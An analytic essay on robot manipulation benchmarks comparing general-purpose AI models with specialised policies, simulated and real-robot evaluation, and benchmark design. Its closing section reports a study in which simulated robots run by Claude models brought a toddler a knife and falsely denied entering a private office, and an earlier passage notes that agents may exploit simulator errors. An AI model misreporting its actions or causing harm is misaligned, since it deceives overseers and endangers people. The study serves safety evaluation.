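General-purpose models now beat specialised policies on several robot benchmarks, although their developers have mostly worked on writing, software and computer use. This counts against the simple version of the argument, that a field develops only the abilities it tests, because robotics benchmarks did little to shape these models.

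OpenAI's own account supports this. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the company's researchers began 2026 expecting to make progress through video-generation models like Sora. They then found that GPT-6 Astra and other general models could control robots directly, and the company moved its robotics researchers into its main research team. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the discovery may not have been the only reason for the move, but the company presents the ability as one it found without aiming for it.

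Nvidia tested models on the 120 simulated tasks of RoboLab. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, against 51.0% for the best specialised model, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). The agent used Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. When the model generated its actions directly, it succeeded 66.3% of the time, according to 宋's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026). So Codex accounts for about a third of the agent's lead, and the model accounts for most of it.

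GPT-6 Astra also briefly held first place on RoboDojo (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). It pauses for seconds at a time to think, which is too slow for most robot work. One doctoral student told Williams that the model was "not very useful" yet but had shocked people in the field.

Whether trained policies lead depends on the kind of test. In *LADDER*, GPT-Policy finished far more long tasks than any trained policy. On HandsOn's dexterous tasks, the best trained policy succeeded far more often than GPT-6 Astra. Demonstrations still help a great deal with difficult finger movements. Some other rankings can't show which approach is better because they include no specialised policies. For example, Artificial Analysis compares language models only with one another in AA-Robotics-Sim.

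### Embodied Agent Arena

The same limitation applies to Embodied Agent Arena, the October 2026 study in which Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8% of manipulation cases. Huang and colleagues compared ten general-purpose models but included no specialised policies. The study is more useful for showing which abilities these models bring to robotics and where they fall short.

Its 1,000 cases come from 32 existing sources and one new set, and they cover five areas:

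- estimating distances, sizes and camera movement from images
- judging where things are in relation to each other
- finding the part of an object to hold or use
- planning household, navigation and laboratory procedures with ready-made actions
- controlling a robot arm and gripper

The manipulation part has 182 cases from 13 sources. A model receives the observations and commands that each source normally provides, with no added vision or control software. The simulator checks the result separately, so a model gets no credit for declaring a task finished.

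Some models did best at planning. GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3% of the 157 planning tasks, Gemini 4 Argon 70.1% and Claude Fable 63.7%. Their manipulation scores were much lower, at 41.8%, 44.0% and 24.7%. The robot-arm suites barely test planning, so these models must have learned most of it elsewhere.

A model could have good spatial judgment and still control the robot poorly. Qwen-Max answered 68.9% of the spatial questions correctly, almost the same as Astra's 69.4%, but completed only 9.3% of the manipulation cases. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.5, though this is a rough figure because there are so few models.

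Writing working code was not the main obstacle either. In 65 of 100 CALVIN episodes, a model's program produced an error at some point. The models later ran code without an error in 62 of these, but finished all five instructions in only three.

Across all ten models, nine of the 100 CALVIN episodes ended with all five instructions complete. Astra did better than most and reached the third instruction in seven of its ten episodes. Based on the published counts, it completed at most 3.7 instructions per episode on average, while the best trained policies averaged more than four by 2025. CALVIN supplies hours of recordings from a desk very similar to the one in the test, and a specialised policy still seems to have the advantage on this kind of test.

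The choice of tasks also decided which model came first. Opus 5.5 completed 87 of the 182 manipulation cases, and Gemini 4 Argon completed 80. Opus's lead came from RoboTwin, which supplied 50 of the cases. Opus completed 23 of those and Gemini completed 14. On the other 132 cases, Gemini led by 66 to 64. Gemini also leads, by 47.4% to 44.5%, if each of the 13 sources counts equally. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, so a company could in good faith advertise the one that ranks its model first.

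### A sudden rise in scores

Playground, which ranks robot policies and invites developers to submit their models, found that scores rose much faster in the autumn of 2026 than before. On the five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the best policy in August 2025 succeeded at least 80% of the time on 17% of tasks. The best policy's share was 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026. Playground has a commercial interest in reporting dramatic progress because it benefits from attention to its rankings, but the share of tasks above a fixed threshold is a fairly simple measure.

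Its main index is harder to interpret. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one rating, like the ratings of chess players. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. π0 has a rating of about 1,250 and GPT-6.2 Astra 2,051, so the odds are:

10^((2,051 − 1,250)/400) ≈ 100 to 1

These odds describe how likely one policy is to score higher than another, not how much higher. A policy that beat another by only two points on every benchmark could have very high odds, so "100 to 1" does not mean that a robot is 100 times as capable. On one set of real robots, even the leading model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each finished task costs about $115 in model use.

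Most of the recent jump came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialised robot policies kept improving at their earlier, slower pace. At first sight, this is strong evidence against the idea that robotics benchmarks steer progress, since the policies built for those benchmarks improved less.

Playground suggests another explanation. These models control robots by writing code, so their robot ratings should track their coding ability. Across 21 language models they mostly do, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, or about nine times the expected odds. Fable 5.2's is 190 points above, or about three times. Also accounting for general intelligence scores hardly changes these gaps.

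The changes between model versions fit this pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 317 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, although its average coding percentile is only seven points higher, at 86 instead of 79. Between two Gemini versions, coding improved more, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Playground suggests that laboratories have begun to train their models specifically for robot use, though it says public results cannot show where the extra gains come from.

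With such training, the original argument would still partly hold. General-purpose models would then lead because their developers had started working on what the robot benchmarks measure. OpenAI pays attention to these results. When the robotics company XDOF reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had doubled its predecessor's score on 16 physical tasks, OpenAI's developer account shared the news and its president, Greg Brockman, praised the model's robotics performance, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

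OpenAI's statements to Shao neither confirm nor rule out robot-specific training. The company says its general models can be applied directly to robotics, which would be true with or without such training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings on professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none on robots. That is weak evidence against robot-specific training, because companies often leave training data out of their announcements.

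Broader spatial ability could also explain part of the gap. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Williams was struck by its three-dimensional models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. A model that has learned to design objects may control a gripper better even without training on robots, and neither coding tests nor general intelligence tests would fully measure that ability. However, spatial scores in Embodied Agent Arena are only weakly linked to manipulation, which is some evidence against this explanation.

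The explanations predict different results on new tests:

| Source of the gains | New robot tasks | Spatial tasks without a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Broader spatial ability | Gains persist | Similar gains |
| Training on robot control in general | Gains persist | Small gains |
| Training on the public robot benchmarks | Gains mostly disappear | Small gains |

Some evidence counts against the last row. On XDOF's tasks, which use physical robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials. Training on the simulated suites alone would be unlikely to produce these results. The model also led on AA-Robotics-Sim, which Artificial Analysis published eight days after the model came out.

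Distinguishing broader spatial ability from general training in robot control is harder. A laboratory could test this most cleanly by training two versions of the same model, one with robot data and one without, and comparing them on tasks neither had seen. Outsiders could make do with a statement from the laboratory of whether the training included robot recordings or simulated robot tasks, and how much.

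Confirming that a developer trained on robot data would not establish why it did so. OpenAI plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027, which gives it a reason to train on robot data whether or not anyone publishes a benchmark. Benchmarks would be responsible only if developers used benchmark scores to choose the training tasks or decide which version to release. One sign of this would be large gains on tasks like those in public suites, such as placing and sorting, with little improvement on equally difficult tasks that the suites leave out, such as building structures that need a temporary support.

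## Can simulation support broader tests, or must they run on real robots?

A simulator can produce thousands of different building tasks in an afternoon, but a tower that stands in simulation may fall over on a real table. Testing on real robots avoids this problem, but every attempt takes somebody's time. Whether a broader benchmark can rely on simulation depends on how large the simulator's errors are and whether they change which system performs best.

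### Where simulators go wrong

Simulators usually represent friction as a single number for each pair of materials, but real friction also changes with dust, moisture and wear. They typically model cloth as a mesh of points and liquid as a collection of particles. Both models are much coarser than the real materials, so simulated folds and thin streams are often wrong.

The simplified shapes that make simulation fast are a problem for tasks with tight fits. A one-millimetre error doesn't matter when a robot puts a carrot on a plate, but the holes in the Functional Manipulation Benchmark leave only 1 to 2 millimetres to spare, so the same error could make a piece impossible to insert, or far too easy.

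Camera images can be wrong too. Zhu and colleagues measured how much shadows matter when a policy trained on real recordings puts a spoon on a towel:

| Setting | Success |
|---|---|
| Simulation without shadows | 12% |
| Simulation with hard-edged shadows | 0% |
| Simulation with soft shadows | 49% |
| Real robot | 42% |

Without a shadow, the spoon seems to float, and the policy misjudges where it will touch the towel. Reflections matter too. When the researchers removed the highlights from a shiny pot, the policy still picked up an eggplant every time, but its success at putting the eggplant in the pot fell from 90% to 10%. The real robot always succeeded, so someone who saw only the 10% might wrongly conclude that the policy cannot use containers.

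Errors like these matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a robot completes 95% of placements in reality but 90% in simulation. If a task requires ten independent placements to succeed, the success rates fall to about 60% and 35%, and the gap grows from 5 points to 25.

Small physical errors, such as the slow slip in most simulators' contacts, also have more time to grow in long episodes. A leaning block that slipped by a tenth of a millimetre per second would move 1 millimetre during a ten-second task and 3 centimetres during a five-minute one.

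Balance leaves even less room for error. In BuilderBench's T-block task, turning the base provides an 8-millimetre margin, which small errors are unlikely to use up. If the robot doesn't turn the base, whether the upper cubes stay up depends on minor details of how the simulator handles contact. A simulator that happened to keep them up would reward the wrong solution.

### Matching success rates or matching the order

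A simulation can reproduce each system's success rate on a real robot, or it can merely rank the systems in the same order as real tests would. If every system succeeded half as often in simulation as in reality, the success rates would be wrong but the ranking would be correct. A ranking is enough to choose between two methods, but somebody deciding whether to put a robot in a kitchen needs the actual success rate.

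Researchers often report a correlation instead, which is 1 when the simulated and real results lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. In the example of the halved success rates, the correlation would be 1. Many papers calculate it across tasks for a single policy, which shows whether tasks that are harder on real robots are also harder in simulation, but not whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

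### Copies of real scenes

SimplerEnv places simulated objects in front of a photograph of the real laboratory and adjusts the simulated arm to respond to commands like the real one. RobotArena-∞ reconstructs its scenes from recordings and tunes the arm's controller in a similar way. *LADDER* reports that results from both have correlated strongly with results on real robots.

Zhu and colleagues found that how well SimplerEnv's results matched those on real robots depended on the policy. For Octo, an older policy, the correlation across four tasks was 0.89. For OpenVLA, it was −0.27 across five tasks, so tasks that were harder in SimplerEnv tended slightly to be easier on the real robot. Both policies attempted one of the tasks, putting an eggplant in a pot. On the real robot, Octo succeeded 10% of the time and OpenVLA 100%, while in SimplerEnv they scored 0% and 20%. SimplerEnv ranked the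 two policies correctly on this task but greatly underestimated OpenVLA's success rate.

Zhu and colleagues were promoting a competing simulator with more realistic lighting. Its correlation was above 0.99 for one of the same two policies and 0.85 for the other. With only four or five tasks, one unusual result can change a correlation a lot.

The company X Square Robot calibrated its simulator more thoroughly, as *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes. Its researchers recorded a real robot's movements, replayed the same commands in simulation, and searched for controller settings that made the simulated path match the real one to within millimetres. For eight tasks, they also adjusted the simulated lights, objects and robot by hand to match the real ones. They then trained a policy only on real demonstrations and tested it both in simulation and on a real robot.

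Across the eight tasks, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.84 for partial progress and 0.74 for task success. With only eight tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.97. On the five easier tasks, such as putting blocks on matching colours, the correlation for task success was 0.96.

The disagreement came mainly from three tasks that need precision. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. After a failed placement in simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the policy couldn't handle folded glasses.

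A policy can also behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. In the examples the researchers compared, the real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated robot needed about ten. The simulated robot retried in nearly every episode. Retries do little harm with only a spoon and a bowl, but next to a half-finished tower each one could knock something over.

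Some of X2Real's 44 tasks depend heavily on the order of steps, such as solving a five-layer Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 31 moves, and stacking 15 blocks. The comparison with real robots included neither of these tasks. It also used only one policy, so it cannot show whether X2Real ranks policies correctly.

### LADDER's check on real robots

*LADDER* does test a ranking, but of only three systems. It ran them on real WidowX and Franka arms, on tasks that required one to five placements, with 12 episodes per system on each task. The table compares simulated and real results for the WidowX on tasks with two or three placements. For each system, the simulated figures combine 600 episodes and the real figures combine 84.

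| System | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the whole instruction | 14% | 1% |
| Policy with an orchestrator and visual checks | 48% | 31% |
| PSP-Agent, which uses movement tools | 63% | 76% |

The three systems rank in the same order in simulation and in reality. The order was also the same on the Franka, where they succeeded in 6%, 58% and 75% of episodes with two to five placements. But the success rates differ between simulation and reality. On the WidowX, both systems with a trained policy did worse in reality, while PSP-Agent did better. The mix of tasks differs somewhat between the two columns, which may explain part of the difference.

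Ranking three systems correctly is weak evidence that a simulator predicts real performance. Three systems can finish in six possible orders, so a simulator unrelated to reality would get the order right one time in six. These three also have very different scores, and a benchmark often has to separate systems that differ by only a few points.

The Franka test was not entirely even either. PSP-Agent was tested a month after the other systems, and on the five-object task it was allowed nearly twice as many steps. In all three of its successes on that task, it placed the fourth object after the other systems would have reached their limit. The researchers also tested PSP-Agent on this task in two rounds and left out the first, in which it failed all 12 attempts. If the first round replaced the second, PSP-Agent would still lead the Franka tests overall, by 67% to 58%.

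### Tests that run only on real robots

Real laboratories differ in their tables, lighting and objects, so their success rates are hard to compare. *RoboArena* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing policies in pairs. An evaluator at one of seven academic institutions picks any task and scene, then runs two policies one after the other from the same starting arrangement without knowing which is which. The benchmark combines the outcomes of many pairings into a ranking.

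RoboArena's 612 comparisons all used one type of Franka set-up. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave a ranking closer to that of an exhaustive test than conventional tests at a single site did. But the paper argues that projects that depend on students and volunteers are hard to sustain. For its own benchmark, the team hired up to 30 full-time operators, who made 5,699 blind comparisons on four kinds of robot in 41 days, or 139 a day. The 124 sites included homes, offices, food courts and factories.

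Ranking the eight systems consistently took many comparisons. With about 1,100 randomly chosen comparisons, an average of 90% of the pairs of systems were in the same order as in the full data, and reaching 95% took about 4,800. Choosing the most informative pairs to compare next cut the number needed for 90% to between 400 and 500.

Evaluators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The systems succeeded in 31% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. Full successes on the hardest tasks are too rare to distinguish between the systems, and partial progress on those tasks averaged only 3.5%.

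*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) takes a more centralised approach, testing policies on shared robots through an online service. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks. This fixed set makes repeated measurements easier to compare than RoboArena's freely chosen tasks do, but it covers far fewer situations.

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) control the scene as tightly as they can. A frame holds the robot's arms, the cameras and the lights in fixed positions. Before each trial, the operator lines up the objects with a transparent image of the required layout. Three people then score every trial without knowing which policy they are watching.

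The real-robot part of RoboDojo has 18 tasks, such as hanging mugs or packing a backpack, for three types of two-armed robot. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 180 overall. The demonstrations average 36 seconds, so these tasks take longer than placing one object but only about a tenth as long as the chores in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. At the demonstrators' pace, 180 trials would take 1.8 hours of robot movement, plus time for resets and scoring.

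In July 2026, the best of ten policies, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of these trials. People steering the same robots succeeded every time, so the tasks were possible. General-purpose models take longer. Playground reported in November that the leading model on RoboDojo-RC's robots needs about 30 minutes for each of the hardest tasks it completes. This figure seems to include failed attempts. If so, at one success in ten attempts, each attempt takes about three minutes, and 180 attempts take about nine hours.

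### Many combinations or real physics?

Ten objects and five containers allow 15,000 different three-placement tasks. One comparison on each would take 108 days at RoboColosseum's pace. A simulator running at the speed Choi and colleagues reached on LIBERO could finish 15,000 episodes in under two and a half hours.

Testing on many different tasks is also not enough to show why systems fail. RoboColosseum used a new task for every comparison, so it covers a wide range of situations, but nobody repeated a task with one obstacle removed. To find out whether an obstacle caused the failures, researchers would need many attempts with it and many without it. This is easy in simulation, but on a real robot somebody has to rebuild the scene for every attempt.

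However, a simulated benchmark may reward a system for exploiting the simulator's errors. A policy trained only on real recordings has had no chance to learn how to do this, but a policy that trains in the simulator, or a general-purpose model that practises there for hours, might find a way to build a tower that stands only in that simulator. Varying the friction and weight of the blocks between episodes makes such tricks less useful, because they have to work under many conditions.

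How much to trust a simulated result also depends on the kind of constraint being tested. A simulator can test order dependence fairly safely, such as having to open a fridge before putting a tomato in it, because no plausible error in friction would let the robot put the tomato into a closed fridge. Simulated results deserve less trust when the question is whether a counterweight holds up an overhanging cube, because the answer depends much more on accurate contact and weight.

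### Combining simulated and real tests

RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks, which use the same software interface as the real ones. In the main simulated comparison, most policies ran 150 episodes per task, or 6,300 in total. This was 35 times as many as on real robots. The simulated tasks test abilities such as precision, memory and carrying out long sequences separately. The designers wanted the simulated and real tasks to test different things, so they did not make the real tasks copies of the simulated ones.

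Ten policies have both simulated and real scores, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.58. Of the 45 pairs of policies, 31 are in the same order in simulation and on the real robots. π0.5 came first in both, but InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. Counting only the real results from the ARX X5, the robot that the simulated tasks use, lowers the correlation to 0.50.

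The simulator may not be the cause of the disagreement, since the tasks were different. Rankings from different real-robot tests can differ just as much. Nguyen and colleagues ranked five policies twice on each of three kinds of real robot, once without task-specific training and once after training on 100 demonstrations of each task. The rank correlations between the two rankings were −0.20, −0.40 and 0.20. These figures are rough because there were only five policies, but they show that testing on real robots doesn't produce a single correct ranking.

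People also did worse in RoboDojo's simulation, where experts succeeded in 76% of attempts overall and 64% on precision tasks. The simulated tasks may be harder, or the experts may have found it harder to steer a simulated robot through a virtual reality headset. Either way, policies' failures on the precision tasks are hard to interpret because experts failed more than a third of the time.

Matched scenes are better for finding a simulator's faults. Zhu and colleagues and X2Real tested the same task in simulation and on real robots, so they could trace disagreements to missing shadows or folded glasses. Neither they nor *LADDER* compared simulated and real results on structures that need a counterweight or a temporary support. Part of that check would be easy for the smaller structures. For example, a person could build the T-block by hand from three cubes to see whether it stands.

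## What would a broader benchmark need?

When a robot fails to clear a table, it may have missed a grasp, overlooked an object, chosen a bad order or faced so many steps that an error was likely. A single success rate does not show which of these caused the failure. A broader benchmark should therefore let researchers vary task length, order dependence, dexterity and perception separately, on tasks that no system could have memorised. Most of these features already exist, but in different benchmarks.

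### Varying one difficulty at a time

Task length is the easiest factor to isolate. In *LADDER*, 138 of the 145 tasks belong to a series whose tasks get longer by adding placements to the same scene. Counted the same way, only 56 of RoboLab's 120 tasks belong to such a series. This design makes tasks repetitive, so LADDER's 145 tasks contain far fewer than 145 different ideas.

Researchers can isolate dexterity by running the same task with different controls, as Berman and colleagues did. If a system can build a BuilderBench structure with the ready-made pick-and-place action but not by controlling the gripper directly, the failure probably came from its movements rather than its plan.

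Perception can be tested the same way, by giving a system exact positions in one test and camera images in another, as long as nothing else changes. *Embodied First Exam* removed exact positions and most restarts together, so its results don't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's lower score came from losing the positions. For finer tests, THE COLOSSEUM varies RLBench tasks along fourteen environmental axes, according to *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026).

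The *X2Real Technical Report* describes an approach that takes less work, sorting tasks by the ability they mainly test. Its reasoning tasks cover generalisation, vision, language and memory. Its manipulation tasks cover precision, two-armed work, tools, moving objects and travel between workspaces. The manipulation tasks vary only in appearance, so an unfamiliar instruction can't affect a precision score. But a memory task and a precision task also differ in their objects and movements, so a gap between the two scores is hard to interpret.

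Separate controls are expensive because the conditions multiply. Two kinds of control and two kinds of observation turn every task into four tests.

### Combining familiar parts in new ways

A generator can produce far more tasks than a designer could write by hand. CompoSuite, which Mendez and colleagues published in 2022, is a simple example. As *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) describes it, each task takes one element from each of four lists:

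- **Arm:** IIWA, Jaco, Gen3 or Panda.
- **Object:** a box, a hollow box, a plate or a dumbbell.
- **Obstacle:** none, a wall in front of the object, a wall in front of the goal, or a doorway near the object.
- **Objective:** pick and place, push, put on a shelf, or put in a bin.

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 tasks. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) used 240 for training and held back the 16 that combine the Panda arm with a wall in front of the object. The training tasks still included that arm with other obstacles and that wall with other arms. Holding back 16 random tasks would have been an easier test, because on average 15 of the 16 Panda-and-wall tasks would have stayed in the training set.

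CompoSuite's tasks involve only one object, so they hardly test the order of steps. RoboCombine, from *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026), combines actions instead. Policies train on single RoboTwin skills and then must perform two in a row, in pairs that were not in the training data. An episode succeeds only if the robot completes both skills in the stated order. The benchmark has 19 of these pairs. Fifty skills would allow 2,450 ordered pairs, though many would make no sense.

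RoboCombine's instructions reveal the order of the two skills by joining them with "then." A broader generator should state only the goal, such as a tomato inside a closed fridge, so that the robot has to work out the order.

Recording training data for generated tasks is more expensive than generating the tasks. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides about a billion control steps of recordings for CompoSuite, across four versions of the dataset. Adding a fifth list with four kinds of order constraint would raise the number of tasks from 256 to 1,024. Recording data for only some of these tasks would save money, and the rest would serve as held-out combinations for testing.

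### Tasks that somebody has solved

If every system fails a task, researchers need to know whether the task can be solved at all. To check this, *LADDER* uses scripted solutions, and BuilderBench mostly uses solutions produced by hand. Ghugare and colleagues also published scripts that let other researchers try BuilderBench's tasks.

Thousands of generated structures would be too many to solve by hand. For block structures, a program could find a building order by starting with the finished building and removing one piece at a time. If the remaining pieces stay standing after each removal, the reverse sequence should be a workable building order, provided that the gripper can put each piece back where it picked it up. The designers would still have to run the reverse sequence in the simulator to confirm that it works.

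Human solvability is one of BuilderBench's four design rules:

- Different tasks should require distinct skills.
- People should be able to solve most of the tasks.
- The tasks should range from very easy to extremely hard.
- A few should have solutions that even the designers don't know.

The rule about distinct skills guards against padding a benchmark with longer versions of the same task. But *LADDER* showed that policies can fail when a task gets longer, even if the extra steps require no new planning. A benchmark therefore needs some repetitive tasks to measure reliability, but these shouldn't count as testing a wide range of abilities.

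The range of difficulty is meant to give weak systems tasks they can improve on. BuilderBench seems to lack tasks of medium difficulty, since its best agents passed most of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. Designers could add some that start from partly built structures, such as the T-block with its base already turned. Tasks with no known solution belong in a separate score, because a zero on them may only mean that the structure is impossible to build.

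### Progress made and progress lost

If one robot puts away nine cups and then knocks two of them out of the cupboard, while another puts away seven and stops, both finish with seven cups in place. But improving their behavior would require different changes.

X2Real divides each task into a graph of subtasks and checks each with a rule. Putting fruit in a microwave, for example, has five subtasks. The benchmark reports a policy's completion rate for each subtask, its average progress, and its success rate. *LADDER* also records why each unmet subgoal is unmet, including cases where the robot completed it and later undid it.

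Such records have to allow for steps that deliberately undo earlier ones. In BuilderBench's leaning tower, removing a support is part of the solution. One approach is to record both the robot's peak progress and its final progress, and to compare the two only in failed episodes. A robot that completes the tower would then lose no credit for moving a cube out of place along the way.

Each check adds code that can contain mistakes, so designers have to test the checks as well as the tasks. They also need to hide the results of the checks from the robot. In X2Real, only the evaluator can read the simulator's exact state.

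### Keeping the test unfamiliar

Ghugare and colleagues warn that BuilderBench's solutions may leak into the training data of future language models, which could then score well without working out the solutions themselves. X2Real's designers worry about the cruder shortcut of memorising particular scenes or the random seeds that produce them, so they recorded their demonstrations in a simulated green-screen booth and set up the tests differently.

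The best of the four policies tested succeeded in 53.9% of episodes under conditions like those in training and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. A test with only familiar conditions would have missed this drop of about 20 points.

Hidden tests also need replacing, because developers learn from every score. X2Real can generate new combinations of objects, layouts and instructions. For BuilderBench, Ghugare and colleagues suggest new block shapes, magnets, and a contest in which one program creates tasks for another to solve.

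If new tests are harder or easier than the old ones, scores from different years can't be compared, as with Meta-World's old and new rewards. Organisers could keep some of the same hidden tasks in every edition to detect changes in difficulty. Somebody also has to pay for the server that runs the hidden tests. Outsiders can't study failures on hidden tasks, so the organisers should publish the tasks when they retire them.

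### A small specification

Numbered cubes on marked places are enough to vary length and order dependence separately. Each cube has to go to a particular place, so the number of cubes is the number of subgoals. There are three levels of order dependence:

- **Free:** all the target places are empty, so the robot can move the cubes in any order.
- **Chain:** each cube has to go where the next one stands, and the last cube goes to an empty place. The last cube must move first.
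- **Loop:** the last cube has to go where the first one stands. No cube can go straight to its target, so one of them has to wait somewhere else.

The table shows how many of the possible orders work if each cube moves only once.

| Level | 2 cubes | 4 cubes | 8 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2 of 2 | 24 of 24 | 40,320 of 40,320 |
| Chain | 1 of 2 | 1 of 24 | 1 of 40,320 |
| Loop | 0 of 2 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 40,320 |

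The cubes and the grasps are the same at every level, and a short script can solve every task. The layouts should scatter the places around the table so that the chain doesn't appear as a neat row. A loop takes one more move than a chain. With four cubes and a 90% success rate per move, that extra move alone lowers the expected success rate from 66% to 59%. A much larger drop would suggest that the robot failed to plan.

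A robot could also avoid most of the planning by moving nearly everything aside first. With eight cubes in a loop, this takes 15 moves instead of 9, so the benchmark should record the number of moves as well as success. The grid covers only mistakes the robot can reverse. Unstable structures like BuilderBench's would need a separate set, because they add physics to the problem.

Adding a test with a single cube, to measure the basic success rate, makes ten cells in total. The number of episodes that each cell needs depends on how precise the results should be. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a measured rate p in n episodes, with z = 1.96, its ends are:

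(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result in one cell | 95% Wilson interval | Episodes for ten cells |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% | 100 |
| 20 of 50 | 28% to 54% | 500 |
| 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% | 1,000 |
| 160 of 400 | 35% to 45% | 4,000 |

Artificial Analysis runs ten episodes of each humanoid task, which is enough to distinguish a system that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but too few for finer comparisons. RoboCombine's 20 episodes per pair are not much better, since 8 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 61% for the success rate. Its 380 episodes together do give a useful estimate of the overall rate.

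Comparing two systems takes more data than measuring one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about:

- 95 episodes if the true success rates are 40% and 60%
- 385 episodes if they are 40% and 50%
- 1,530 episodes if they are 40% and 45%

A hundred episodes per cell is therefore a reasonable minimum. That is enough to detect large differences in single cells, and combining the three cells in a row gives 300 episodes, which can detect a difference of about 11 points. Each episode should have its own layout, because 100 attempts at one layout would mostly measure how hard that layout is. Both systems should be tested on the same layouts, so neither gets an easier set by luck.

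Running the full grid with two kinds of control and two kinds of observation would take 4,000 episodes. At the prices in *LADDER*, this would cost about $16,000 for GPT-Policy and $520 for PSP-Agent. A laboratory with less money could run the full grid only in the easiest condition, with exact positions and ready-made actions, and run a few cells in the others.

### Time, attempts and money

These prices also show why a benchmark should report more than success. *LADDER* notes that some of the systems it tested use impractical budgets. A robot that takes nine hours and 50 resets to build a tower may be interesting as research but would be useless in a kitchen. Benchmarks should report each score with the practice allowed, the number of attempts, the elapsed time and the cost. Artificial Analysis fixes the amount of practice and publishes time and cost alongside its scores. Costs go out of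 date quickly as model prices change, so a benchmark should also report token counts or computing time.

Human completion times would make the results comparable with those of other AI systems. A 60% success rate on block stacking can't be meaningfully compared with a 60% success rate on programming tasks, but minutes of human work mean roughly the same thing in both fields. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this idea to nine existing benchmarks. The study assumes that the odds of failure grow by a constant factor each time task length doubles. On METR's own software tasks, the factor is about 1.8, so a model that completes half of one-hour tasks (a 50% horizon of one hour) would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks.

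Time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were then between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use through a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, and METR suggests that poor tools may be one reason. For one such benchmark, the developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Robot arms also depend on accurate movement, so they could plausibly resemble either computer use or self-driving.

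The July 2025 study did not estimate a horizon for robot manipulation and listed RLBench only among possible future experiments. The later *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on tasks with a robot dog. Those tasks included working out how to connect to the robot, so the times are little help in estimating how long a person would take to do a physical chore.

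A benchmark should therefore specify whether its human times are for doing the task by hand, steering the robot, or programming it. Steering times already exist for the BEHAVIOR Challenge. The 2026 winner fully completed about half of the chores, so its 50% horizon would be very roughly six minutes of remote control, the length of an average demonstration. This estimate is crude because the chores vary in length and the system could train on demonstrations of the same chores.

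A time horizon also makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. METR found that this barely holds for questions about videos, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell only from 81.7% on clips under two minutes to 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. In robotics, length predicted difficulty fairly well in *HandsOn*. It probably wouldn't for puzzles like the T-block, which takes only three placements, yet agents that could place nine cubes failed to solve it. The grid would show whether tasks of the same length are equally hard at every level of order dependence. If they aren't, each level needs its own horizon.

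### Harm as an outcome

A robot can hurt someone while completing its task, and a success predicate that checks only the final positions would still record a success. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each model faced the same situations once as a written hypothetical and once while controlling a simulated robot.

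The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the rates do not reflect how often such failures would happen in the real world.

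The comparison is still good evidence that text tests can overestimate how safely a model will control a robot. It also shows why a benchmark needs a control condition for perception, in which the model receives an exact description of the scene, including the toddler. If the model then stopped bringing the knife, the problem would be mostly perception. The private office case also needs a check that compares what the robot did with what the model reports.

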